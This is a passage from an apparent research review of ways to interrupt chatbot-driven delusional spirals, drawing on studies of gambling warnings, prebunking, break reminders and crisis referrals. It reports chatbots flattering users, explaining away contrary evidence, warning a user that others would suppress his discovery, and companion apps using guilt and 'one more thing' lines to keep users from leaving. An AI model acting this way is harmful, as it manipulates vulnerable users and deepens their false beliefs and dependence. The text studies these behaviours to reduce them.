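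That comparison exaggerates the effect. Before the change, a player who bet the tenth deposit within ten minutes and then went to bed counted as having carried on. Under the new rule, the same player could not place those bets, so if he went to bed, he counted as someone the break had stopped. A fairer comparison would include only bets placed more than an hour after the deposit. The next day, 71% of players bet again, slightly more than the 66% before the change. Auer and Griffiths found no difference in how much people were gambling about three weeks later.

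### Why laboratory and field results differ

Laboratory participants rarely risk their own money. Galipeau, Jacques and colleagues point out in *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions* that people who play with the researchers' money can't lose more than they can afford. These participants may also guess the purpose of a warning and behave as they think the researchers want. Caillon's participants did bet their own money, and the messages had no clear effect on their behaviour that day, although a trial of 58 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

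Attention probably matters as well. The Danish authority suggests that occasional, easily dismissed pop-ups are too weak to draw players' attention away from websites designed to hold it. Even on the Behavioural Insights Team's simulated site, which had none of the usual promotions, only 42% to 55% of participants remembered seeing a safer-gambling message. Habituation may widen the gap, because a laboratory study usually measures the response to the first few messages, while regular customers may have closed the same pop-up dozens of times.

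The field experiments also tested different messages from the laboratory studies. Limit reminders did especially well in the laboratory, but neither the Danish nor the Swedish experiment included one. Limit reminders therefore remain promising, though the evidence for them comes from small studies with little or no follow-up.

One weakness of field experiments is that they depend on gambling companies. Galipeau and colleagues describe a study in which a venue owner asked the researchers to shorten a message from 15 seconds to 10 and show it once an hour instead of four times. A disappointing result may therefore reflect what the company was willing to show. Mark Griffiths, who co-wrote the meta-analysis and the studies of breaks in Norway and Britain, has disclosed consultancy work for gaming companies and research funding from Norsk Tipping to his university. An AI company that tests its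 own pop-up would have a similar conflict of interest.

### From slot machines to chatbots

Gambling messages had a moderate average effect in the laboratory but no detectable benefit on the Danish sites. This gap is a reason to discount the chatbot trials too, since nearly all of them used recruited participants. Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophancy warnings had no reliable effect on how people judged their own conduct, even under trial conditions.

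The Swedish trial suggests that few users will accept an optional self-check. People in a spiral may be even less likely to accept one, because a gambler can see the balance falling, while someone like Allan Brooks thinks he is making progress. The Norwegian results also suggest that few users will stay away after a break reminder they can dismiss at once.

A slot machine game stays the same after a gambler closes a warning, but a chatbot user can ask the chatbot what the warning means. A sycophantic chatbot may then explain it away, as ChatGPT explained away experts' failure to answer Brooks. A fixed pop-up could therefore do worse in a chatbot than on a gambling site. But a chatbot can also respond to the user's own reasons, which none of these pop-ups could do. That approach lowered belief in conspiracy theories, though gambling research can't show how well it would work in a spiral.

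A gambling break succeeds if it stops someone from betting, since that saves money even if the person still believes in a lucky streak. A break from a chatbot may not be enough, because in a spiral the belief can do harm while the app is closed. For example, Micky Small was away from her screen when she went to the beach and the bookstore.

The limit reminder may be the most useful idea to borrow. It reminds players of a limit they set before they became absorbed, so it doesn't have to persuade them of anything new. A chatbot could ask a user early on what would count as evidence against an idea, save the answer and show it again later. Before she left for the beach, Small might have written that she would stop believing in Aven if nobody came. None of the chatbot trials described so far has tested such a message, and it would have to reach users while they still had doubts.

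## Prebunking and warning labels against misinformation

Prebunking, also called inoculation, means warning people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. The psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines, which use a weakened germ to prepare the body for the real one. An inoculation message warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weak example and explains what is wrong with it. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, recounts McGuire's finding that this protects a belief better than giving people more arguments for it.

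McGuire's method defended one belief against particular arguments. Newer versions mostly teach people to recognize a manipulation technique, such as scaremongering, so that one lesson can cover many false claims. For example, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) tested a 19-second video shown among Instagram stories. The video warned viewers about emotional manipulation, then showed them an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". In the online game Bad News, players instead learn six techniques by using them to spread their own mild, humorous misinformation on a simulated social network.

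### From the laboratory to YouTube

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five animated videos of about 90 seconds. Each covered one manipulation technique, such as scapegoating or the false dichotomy (presenting two options as if there were no others). In six experiments, about 6,500 Americans watched one of these videos or a video about freezer burn. They then rated ten social media posts, some of which used the technique.

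The effects were smaller for outcomes closer to behaviour. In the first five experiments, effect sizes were 0.28 to 0.68 for recognising the technique, 0.10 to 0.32 for telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones, and 0.10 to 0.22 for choosing which posts to share. Two of the five videos had no significant effect on sharing.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers answered one question about which technique a headline used. Across 22,632 answers, recognition was about 5% higher among viewers than in a matched group who had not seen a video. The effect size was 0.09, just under 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter to them. At about five cents a view, even a small effect may be worth paying for. But every test headline used one of the techniques, so the researchers could not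 tell whether viewers had also become suspicious of honest headlines.

The effect was much larger in the Instagram study. In a one-question poll, 60% of those who had seen the video recognised the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of the control group. But the groups were not fully random, and the treatment group's poll was open only to people who had watched at least half of the video. To get 403 answers from each group, the researchers targeted 188,137 people for the control group but only 45,285 for the treatment group. The people who answered after seeing the video were probably already more interested in the subject, which would account for some of the 21-point gap.

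### Better judgement or more suspicion

Someone can catch more false headlines simply by calling more headlines false, so researchers try to measure discernment, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Suppose a person judges 100 false headlines and 100 true ones before and after watching a prebunking video.

| | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | Difference | d′ |
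|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the video | 50 | 8 | 42 | 1.4 |
| Afterwards, if only more suspicious | 70 | 20 | 50 | 1.4 |
| Afterwards, if better at telling them apart | 70 | 8 | 62 | 1.9 |

The last column shows d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, as Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*. To calculate it, researchers convert the two percentages into positions on a bell curve and subtract one from the other. This separates skill at telling true from false from a general readiness to call things false.

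In the second row, the person catches 20 more false headlines and wrongly rejects 12 more true ones. Their d′ has not improved, but the simple difference has risen from 42 to 50. Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, warns that difference scores can lead researchers to report better discernment when people have only become more suspicious. Roozenbeek and colleagues' laboratory results for trust and sharing are difference scores.

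In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed data from five experiments on inoculation games and found that the games made people more suspicious but not more discerning. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports the same pattern in separate data. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and reached a similar conclusion about inoculation and media literacy training. However, a further analysis found some improvement in discernment after three to four weeks. Paying people improved their discernment without making them more suspicious, so some of their mistakes probably came from not trying very hard.

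Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the supporters' own research group. If they all used false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, pooling more of them would not fix that.

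Other large trials mostly favour the supporters, though not decisively. *Combating misinformation* compared nine interventions in the same setting, with 33,233 Americans, and found that a wide variety of them improved discernment. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation about accuracy helped people judge false statements against climate action (an effect size of 0.11) but not the three other kinds of statement tested. The added suspicion may also be partly an artefact of test design, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. Prebunking probably improves discernment a little in some settings, but the two pooled analyses disagree too much for confidence about the average effect.

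Suspicion is harmful when most of what people read is true. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 194,438 people and found that they already told true news from false quite well. They were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, so more suspicion would add to their more common mistake of doubting true news.

In a delusional spiral, much of what the chatbot tells the user about the belief is false, so general distrust of that chatbot could help even if the user's discernment did not improve. But distrust could also lead the user to reject a correction. Allan Brooks, for example, might have ignored Gemini's assessment of his discovery if he had learned to distrust all chatbots. A lesson about manipulation in general could also make a user more suspicious of relatives and experts who disagree with the chatbot.

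### How quickly the effect fades

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed people for about a month in experiments with 11,759 participants in total. Some received a booster after eight or nine days. The table shows effect sizes compared with people who were not inoculated.

| Format | Straight afterwards | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
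|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the scientific consensus on climate change | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The game's effect was large at first, but by the ninth day it had fallen to 0.24 and was no longer significant. The text lost about half of its effect in eight days. Its booster seemed to help, although the difference between people who had it and those who had only the original text could be due to chance. The paper is inconsistent about how long the videos' effect lasts. In the abstract it lasts up to a month, but in the discussion it loses significance within two weeks. The booster experiment supports the longer estimate.

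How much people remembered was the best predictor of whether the effect lasted. In the video experiment, a booster that explained again how to spot emotional manipulation produced an effect of 0.44. One that only reminded people of the threat produced 0.26, barely more than no booster. This suggests that repeating "AI can mislead you" in a chatbot will do little unless the message also reminds users what to look for. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* similarly found that specific tips worked better than general ones and that people who remembered more of the tips judged headlines better.

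Van der Linden and colleagues report that the gap on Instagram was still 22 points after five months. It would be remarkable for a 19-second video to have an effect that lasted so long, but different people probably answered the second poll, and the results could still be skewed by who chose to answer.

### Accuracy prompts and fact-checks

An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether something is true, without telling them whether it is. It is the closest thing in this research to a chatbot asking "Are you sure?" The idea is that people sometimes share posts they would recognise as false if they stopped to think, so researchers have mostly measured sharing.

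In surveys, accuracy prompts have a modest effect on what people say they would share. Pennycook and Rand, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 people, and found that prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10%. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* found a similar reduction of 9.4% in its trial.

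Effects on real platforms are smaller and brief. Lin and Pennycook (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, report a field experiment with 33 million Facebook users, some of whom saw accuracy prompts in place of a few ordinary advertisements. Among users who had shared misinformation the week before, the first prompt reduced the proportion who did so again within the hour by 2.6%, or about six fewer people in every 10,000. Over the full three weeks, during which users saw about three prompts on average, the prompts had no detectable effect.

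A second experiment, on Twitter, showed people about three prompts a day for more than a week. The researchers rotated 50 videos so that users would not start to ignore them. Active users who had recently shared low-quality content became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share it. Frequent and varied prompts may therefore work better than occasional ones, though the two experiments also differed in platform and how they defined misinformation.

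These results concern sharing and do not show that anyone stopped believing anything. On belief, the analysis of 30 prebunking experiments found that accuracy prompts had no significant effect on discernment or suspicion. Lin and Pennycook explain that a prompt reduces sharing only to the extent that people already think the content is inaccurate. If the same is true of chatbots, asking "Are you sure?" might stop a user who already doubts a discovery from emailing a security agency about it, but would not stop a user who is certain.

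Fact-checks, which give a verdict on a particular claim, can change belief. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false claims on a four-point scale. In the United States, fact-checks lowered ratings of false claims by about 0.35 points, more than tips or news coverage did. Several interventions also lowered ratings of true claims, by about 0.1 points. Only fact-checks improved Americans' discernment between true and false claims, and all the effects had disappeared a week later. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* similarly found that tips made Americans more sceptical of both accurate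 and inaccurate cancer news.

The effect of fact-check labels on sharing is harder to isolate on real platforms. Lin and Pennycook describe labelling and algorithmic demotion (showing a post to fewer people) as largely effective at limiting the influence of misinformation that someone has already identified. When a platform does both, sharing may fall only because fewer people saw the post.

A chatbot company would also struggle to label the claims in a spiral. Fact-checkers work on claims that circulate publicly, while a spiral produces new claims for one person, such as the claim that Micky Small's soulmate existed.

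### Inoculating people against a chatbot

Komissarov proposes adapting inoculation to AI, including its sycophancy. Learners experience a chatbot's failures in a safe setting as well as hearing about them. They are supposed to move from enthusiasm through disappointment to a better sense of when to trust it. In Komissarov's course for 57 students, one student asked an AI to review a project's statistical method. The AI praised the method and missed a basic error that a classmate noticed immediately. The student then began asking "what's wrong with this approach?" before asking for approval.

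Komissarov also suggests a game like Bad News in which players build sycophantic conversations themselves. The proposal is untested, since the course had no control group and Komissarov's observations were informal. Trials of brief warnings, including Marvel and Ju's trial of inoculation against sycophancy, have had mixed results.

Timing is the first obstacle. A company could easily show a lesson when someone opens an account, but Small had used ChatGPT for about a year and a half before its replies turned to her past lives. Judging by the evidence from Maertens and colleagues, a single lesson would have lost most of its effect by then. Regular boosters might help if users watched them, but Johnson and Madsen (2024) found in *Inoculation hesitancy* that people thought they were better than average at detecting misinformation and that others would benefit more from inoculation than they would.

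Inoculation can also work after exposure, which Maertens and colleagues call "therapeutic" use. The news reports about Brooks may have worked this way for Chad Nicholls and James. A short video could show users the same kind of flattery earlier in a spiral.

Users may still fail to apply the lesson to themselves. In most prebunking experiments, people judge headlines written by strangers, on subjects that have little to do with who they are. In a spiral, the idea often feels like the user's own, and the chatbot praises their talent or importance. Komissarov acknowledges that classic inoculation protects an existing attitude from attack, whereas learning when to trust an AI is a new skill. The course also does little about emotional attachment, which was central to Small's spiral.

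Inoculation can protect false beliefs too. A chatbot's warning that others want to suppress the user's discovery, as in one of Moore and colleagues' logs, prepares the user to dismiss later objections from a sister or a doctor. A lesson for chatbot users should therefore describe flattery specifically and suggest a way to test for it, such as telling a different chatbot that the idea is someone else's and asking what is wrong with it. A vague warning about people who want to deceive them could make the spiral worse.

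People who already believe misinformation are harder to help. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled results from 27,996 people and found a small average effect of 0.16 (on a scale very similar to d). Interventions that checked specific claims and were tailored to particular beliefs could exceed 0.3. In PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, one of the researchers says that examining dates, quotations and contradictions tends to work better than teaching general rules of scepticism. This is consistent with the results of the tailored debunking dialogues, where most of the effect came from evidence.

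Roozenbeek and colleagues found that their videos worked about equally well for people with stronger and weaker conspiracy beliefs. But they measured how well people judged unfamiliar posts, not whether people gave up beliefs they already held. A user could learn to recognise flattery in someone else's conversation and still think the praise in their own was deserved.

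## Break reminders and time limits on social media and chatbots

A session break requires less of users than a warning does, because they only have to stop for a while, not change their minds. Social media companies and app makers have tried four main ways of getting people to stop.

- A dismissible reminder suggests a break, and the user can close it with one tap. ChatGPT's break pop-up works this way.
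- A default limit applies to everyone in a group, such as teenagers, unless they or their parents override it.
- A self-set limit blocks an app once the user has spent the amount of time they chose in advance.
- A delay makes the user wait a few seconds before an app opens.

### Limits and delays on phones

TikTok introduced a prompt that appears by default once a teenager has used the app for 60 minutes in a day. In the company's own test, the prompt lowered teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) attributes these figures to internal documents in lawsuits by US states. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports Kentucky's allegation that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the feature reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%. Kentucky also alleges that TikTok's measures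 of success included public trust but not screen time.

If those allegations are true, TikTok had little interest in making the prompt effective, so the prompt's failure doesn't show that every default limit would fail. The average could also hide a larger effect on the heaviest users. Stricter defaults may follow. DesignRush, a marketing trade site, reports that a legal settlement commits Meta to a two-hour limit for teenagers.

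Limits that users set themselves have worked much better. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily limit for each app on their phone. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases users could not lift a limit immediately.

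Over 12 weeks, this group spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) than the control group on social media, YouTube and web browsers. This is the average for everyone who could set limits, including those who never did. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that 89% set limits, and the original paper found that 78% kept limits strict enough to restrict their use until the final weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

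A company that only added such a tool to its settings would probably see a smaller effect. Allcott and colleagues' surveys guided people through choosing limits that matched how much they wanted to use their phones, and the researchers think the effect would have been weaker without this help. Most large platforms and phones already have time limits, but people rarely use them. IE University's *Why We Prefer Awareness Over Action in the Attention Economy* describes a study in which people were more interested in tools that track phone use than in tools that restrict it, even though they thought the restrictive tools reduced screen time more.

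The experiment also varied how easily people could override a limit. Some could extend it immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. Allcott and colleagues are still analysing this comparison, which could show how much of the benefit remains when people can easily override a limit. Users can currently override Apple's and Google's built-in limits immediately.

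The app one sec uses the fourth approach. When someone tries to open an app they have chosen to restrict, it shows a message, makes them wait briefly and offers the option not to continue. One sec's website cites a six-week field study of 280 people, who turned back in 36% of their attempts to open a restricted app. They also tried to open these apps 37% less often than in the first week. People may install such an app when their use is unusually high, so some of the 37% fall might have happened anyway.

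Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) studied how people used one sec over a longer period. Users tried to open the restricted apps less often over time, but became more likely to continue past the delay when they did. The researchers think people were using their phones more intentionally. Habituation could produce the same pattern if users learn to wait out the delay without thinking about it.

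### Less use, but little change in mood

Allcott and colleagues also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, during the three weeks they were offered. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that a temporary reduction can weaken a habit.

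The effects on well-being were much smaller. Overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the paid group and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 in the group that could set limits. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither approach significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Both groups reported losing less sleep to their phones, which may matter more for a spiral than a small change in average mood.

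The surveys covered addiction and well-being, so the experiment can't show whether spending less time on social media weakens a belief acquired there. The experiment also depended on people wanting to cut down, and at the start about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. A person in a spiral may be especially likely to feel this way. Allan Brooks believed he had to prevent a disaster, so a tool for spending less time with ChatGPT would probably have seemed irrelevant to him. He would have had to set a limit before his beliefs escalated.

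### Interrupting a decision

Some prompts interrupt a particular action, such as sharing a post, instead of a long session. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, note proposals to reduce misinformation by asking people to reflect or pass a short test before they share something. Lin and Pennycook's large trials of accuracy prompts did not test this approach because the prompts appeared as advertisements, whether or not the user was about to post.

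A chatbot could interrupt at a similar moment, such as when Brooks asked for help with a warning to a government agency or when Micky Small was about to leave for the beach. But it would have to recognise the decision as risky, and some users would act without telling it first.

Chen and Gero tested smaller obstacles within a chatbot conversation. They gave 24 people short writing tasks and six altered versions of a chatbot. In one version, users had to hold down four keys to read a reply. In another, each reply disappeared after 15 seconds and users had to reveal it again. A third answered only with questions that challenged the user's assumptions. All six versions made the work harder and slower than with an ordinary chatbot, but they also made people feel the finished text was more their own.

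The researchers considered making people wait much longer for each reply, but dropped the idea because it might feel like a punishment. They wanted people to think more while using a chatbot, and none of the tasks involved a false belief. The version that only asked questions is the most relevant to spirals because it replaces affirmation with a challenge on every turn, but a user who came for reassurance could easily switch to another product.

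### The nearest evidence on chatbot breaks

There appears to be no published trial of break reminders in chatbots. OpenAI announced its pop-up without any figures on how many people stop when they see it. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), the company measures success by whether users return, not by how long they stay. By that standard, a user who took a break and returned the next morning to a conversation that was escalating a harmful belief would count as a success.

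Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested a different kind of notice during people's everyday chatbot use. Their browser extension sends each exchange to another language model, by default from a different company. If that model detects a problem such as flattery or overconfidence, a small label appears under the reply, and users can click it for an explanation. After two weeks, nearly all of the 45 participants said they were more aware of the possible harms of AI, but this awareness did not necessarily lead to visible changes in behaviour. The labels never interrupted the conversation, and a notice that did might work better or might just annoy people more.

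The closest thing to a trial of breaks tested something much more drastic than a pop-up. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group stayed off AI for their whole assigned period.

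Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The longer break also led people to see others in person more often and feel more supported. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. People in the two-week group also reported using AI less than the others did, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between groups.

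About 8% of the two-week group's written answers described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI, while 42% described little or no change in their social lives. So a break can lead people to ask others for help, but not reliably, even when it lasts two weeks.

These results have limits even as evidence about loneliness. Participants knew whether they were assigned a one-day or two-week break, and the two-week group could earn $80, compared with less than $6 for the one-day group. By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Adjusting for this difference in dropout gave similar estimates.

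These results are harder to apply to escalating harmful beliefs. Conviction was not one of the trial's main outcomes, and 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. All participants had also agreed to give up AI in return for payment, which someone who thinks the chatbot is conscious might refuse to do. Because both groups took at least a day off, the trial measured the effect of 13 extra days and can't show the effect of a one-day or ten-minute break. People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more, but those who spent more time on it each day did not.

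### Whether heavy chatbot use causes the harm

If heavy use makes people lonelier or more dependent, reducing it should help. In a relevant trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to different conversation topics. According to the revised abstract of October 2025, these assignments had no significant effect.

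People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But the researchers didn't randomise how long people used it, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. Use was also very light. Participants averaged about five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, compared with about 14 hours for Brooks.

Other long studies also leave the cause uncertain. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a month of conversations with an AI that sought a relationship had no discernible effect on emotional or social health, compared with a single conversation at the start. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI about a year apart. Those who remained heavily engaged had lower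 well-being, and less time spent with people in person accounted for most of the link. This fits Zhao and colleagues' results, but the survey can't show whether heavy use or lower well-being came first.

### Chatbots that keep users talking

A chatbot may also make it harder for a user to take a break. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

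In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so an app can offer companionship without making it hard to leave.

The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 adults. Each participant talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply. They could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

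| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says it wants to tell the user "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while some of the other replies made people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one offered to talk again later that evening.

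In a second experiment, the line "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so its effect does not seem to depend on a long relationship. In a third, the line did not make people significantly more inclined to abandon the app than a neutral goodbye did, so companies have little commercial reason to drop it.

The extra time was only about a minute, and participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to. But a user whose beliefs are spiraling has many unfinished stories, such as a discovery to prove or a soulmate to meet, that a chatbot can use to hold their attention. A company that shows a break pop-up should also check what its chatbot writes when a user takes the advice. The user's goodbye may be a good moment to support a break. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets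 of chat records, and more often in longer conversations.

### What a break could do for someone in a spiral

The trials of phone limits and AI abstinence offer some support for the idea that a break might help by giving people more sleep and more time with others. None tested whether a break also interrupts the momentum of a conversation.

The amount of time a break removes matters a great deal. If Brooks had reduced his use by 16%, as people with self-set phone limits did, he would still have talked to ChatGPT for about 12 hours a day. Under the two-hour daily limit that California plans for children, he would have had 42 hours over the three weeks instead of 300. The eight hours before he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional would have been spread over four days, with three nights in between and more chances to mention the idea to someone who could check it.

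Even if a break slows the escalation, the user can still end up with the same harmful belief, because both the belief and the chatbot's memory can outlast the break. None of the trials described here measured whether a false belief weakens during a break or returns to its old strength afterwards.

An enforced break can also cause distress. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who wanted to stop using companion chatbots but struggled to, and warns that after a sudden restriction some users may feel that their companion has died. The paper recommends helping users leave on their own terms, partly because video game players are less frustrated when they can save their progress before stopping. When harmful beliefs are escalating, though, the saved progress would include the story the chatbot has been building,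 so a gentler exit could also make that story easier to resume.

A limit on one chatbot may send the user to another. The second chatbot could continue the spiral, but it could also help the user escape it. Brooks began to escape his spiral when he described his discovery to Gemini. Zhao and colleagues' blocker, which covered dozens of AI services, would have stopped him from asking Gemini.

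## Referral to crisis lines and to other people

A user who takes a break may or may not talk to anyone else. A referral message gives the user someone to contact, but some people drop out at every step between seeing it and getting help. Suppose 1,000 chatbot users need help.

| Step | Share of those remaining who get this far | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot shows a referral | 80% | 800 |
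| The user reads it | 80% | 640 |
| The user clicks the link or notes the number | 60% | 384 |
| The user makes contact | 70% | 269 |
| The contact helps | 70% | 188 |

In this invented example, no step loses more than 40% of people, but the referral helps fewer than one in five. Showing the referral to everyone would raise the number helped only to 235. Laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate this first step, showing the referral.

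### Showing the referral

General-purpose chatbots now do well at the first step, recommending outside help, at least when the user is explicit. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, each opening with a statement such as "I have thought about killing myself". The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them. The chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs recommended it far less reliably, though a scripted opening line is easier to recognise than a remark deep in a long conversation. Companion chatbots may be further behind. According to HealthDay's *companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots*, 73% of general assistants' responses in one test referred the user to a specific resource, compared with 11% of companions'.

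In Nepal and colleagues' study, the scripted user then turned down the referral up to ten times, with replies such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

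A chatbot could give up on the referral and still attend to the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply during this phase, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 2%. No one has tested which approach gets more people to accept help. But the chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could deepen the dependence that a referral should reduce. Only 2% of the replies that urged the user to get help asked what was stopping them.

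The researchers tested the models through the programming interface. Kirgis and colleagues' comparison suggests that these figures may therefore not match what the public sees in the apps.

### Following the referral

No AI company appears to have published how often users click on a crisis line's link or go on to call. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence, from a survey of 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept suggesting one, and one respondent found the repeated suggestion frustrating. However, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. The respondents were recruited through a mental health charity and most were satisfied with the chatbot, so they may not be typical. The survey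 also can't show whether the chatbot led anyone to seek care or talk to a peer.

People can respond to a referral message without acting on it, so response rates alone don't show whether a referral worked. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. Several times a day, participants rated their intent to kill themselves from 0 to 10. Any rating above 1 opened an automated tool that offered crisis services and answered common objections to using them. The tool appeared 221 times to 36 people, who responded to it 87% of the time, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards. The threshold was low, so many of them may not have needed one.

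Search engines have shown helpline panels for much longer. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, analysed suicide-related searches on Bing and Google in four places. In two of them, Hong Kong and Taiwan, only Google showed the panels. People were about equally likely to make further suicide-related searches on either engine. Among Bing users, 38.6% of those who clicked on the panel searched again, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The panels did no visible harm, but search records can't show whether anyone phoned the number.

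### Answering people's reasons for not calling

The most encouraging result comes from Koko, an online service where people post about their troubles and other users reply. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019), randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the service. The trial covers the 1,580 people whose posts Koko's software and moderators then flagged as signs of a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. One group also had to say how likely they were to use the services, and only 22% of that group chose "very likely".

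The rest of that group saw a menu of possible reasons for not using the services. The most common choices were "I just want to chat" (53%) and not wanting the police called (43%). Tapping a reason brought up a short reply. People worried about the police, for example, read that fewer than 1% of calls lead to an emergency visit.

Some hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who answered, 48.9% of the group that received the extra questions and replies said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is about one additional user for every 11 people who received the intervention. But only 41% of participants answered the follow-up. If everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one additional user for every 23 people. The outcome was also self-reported, and Morris co-founded Koko.

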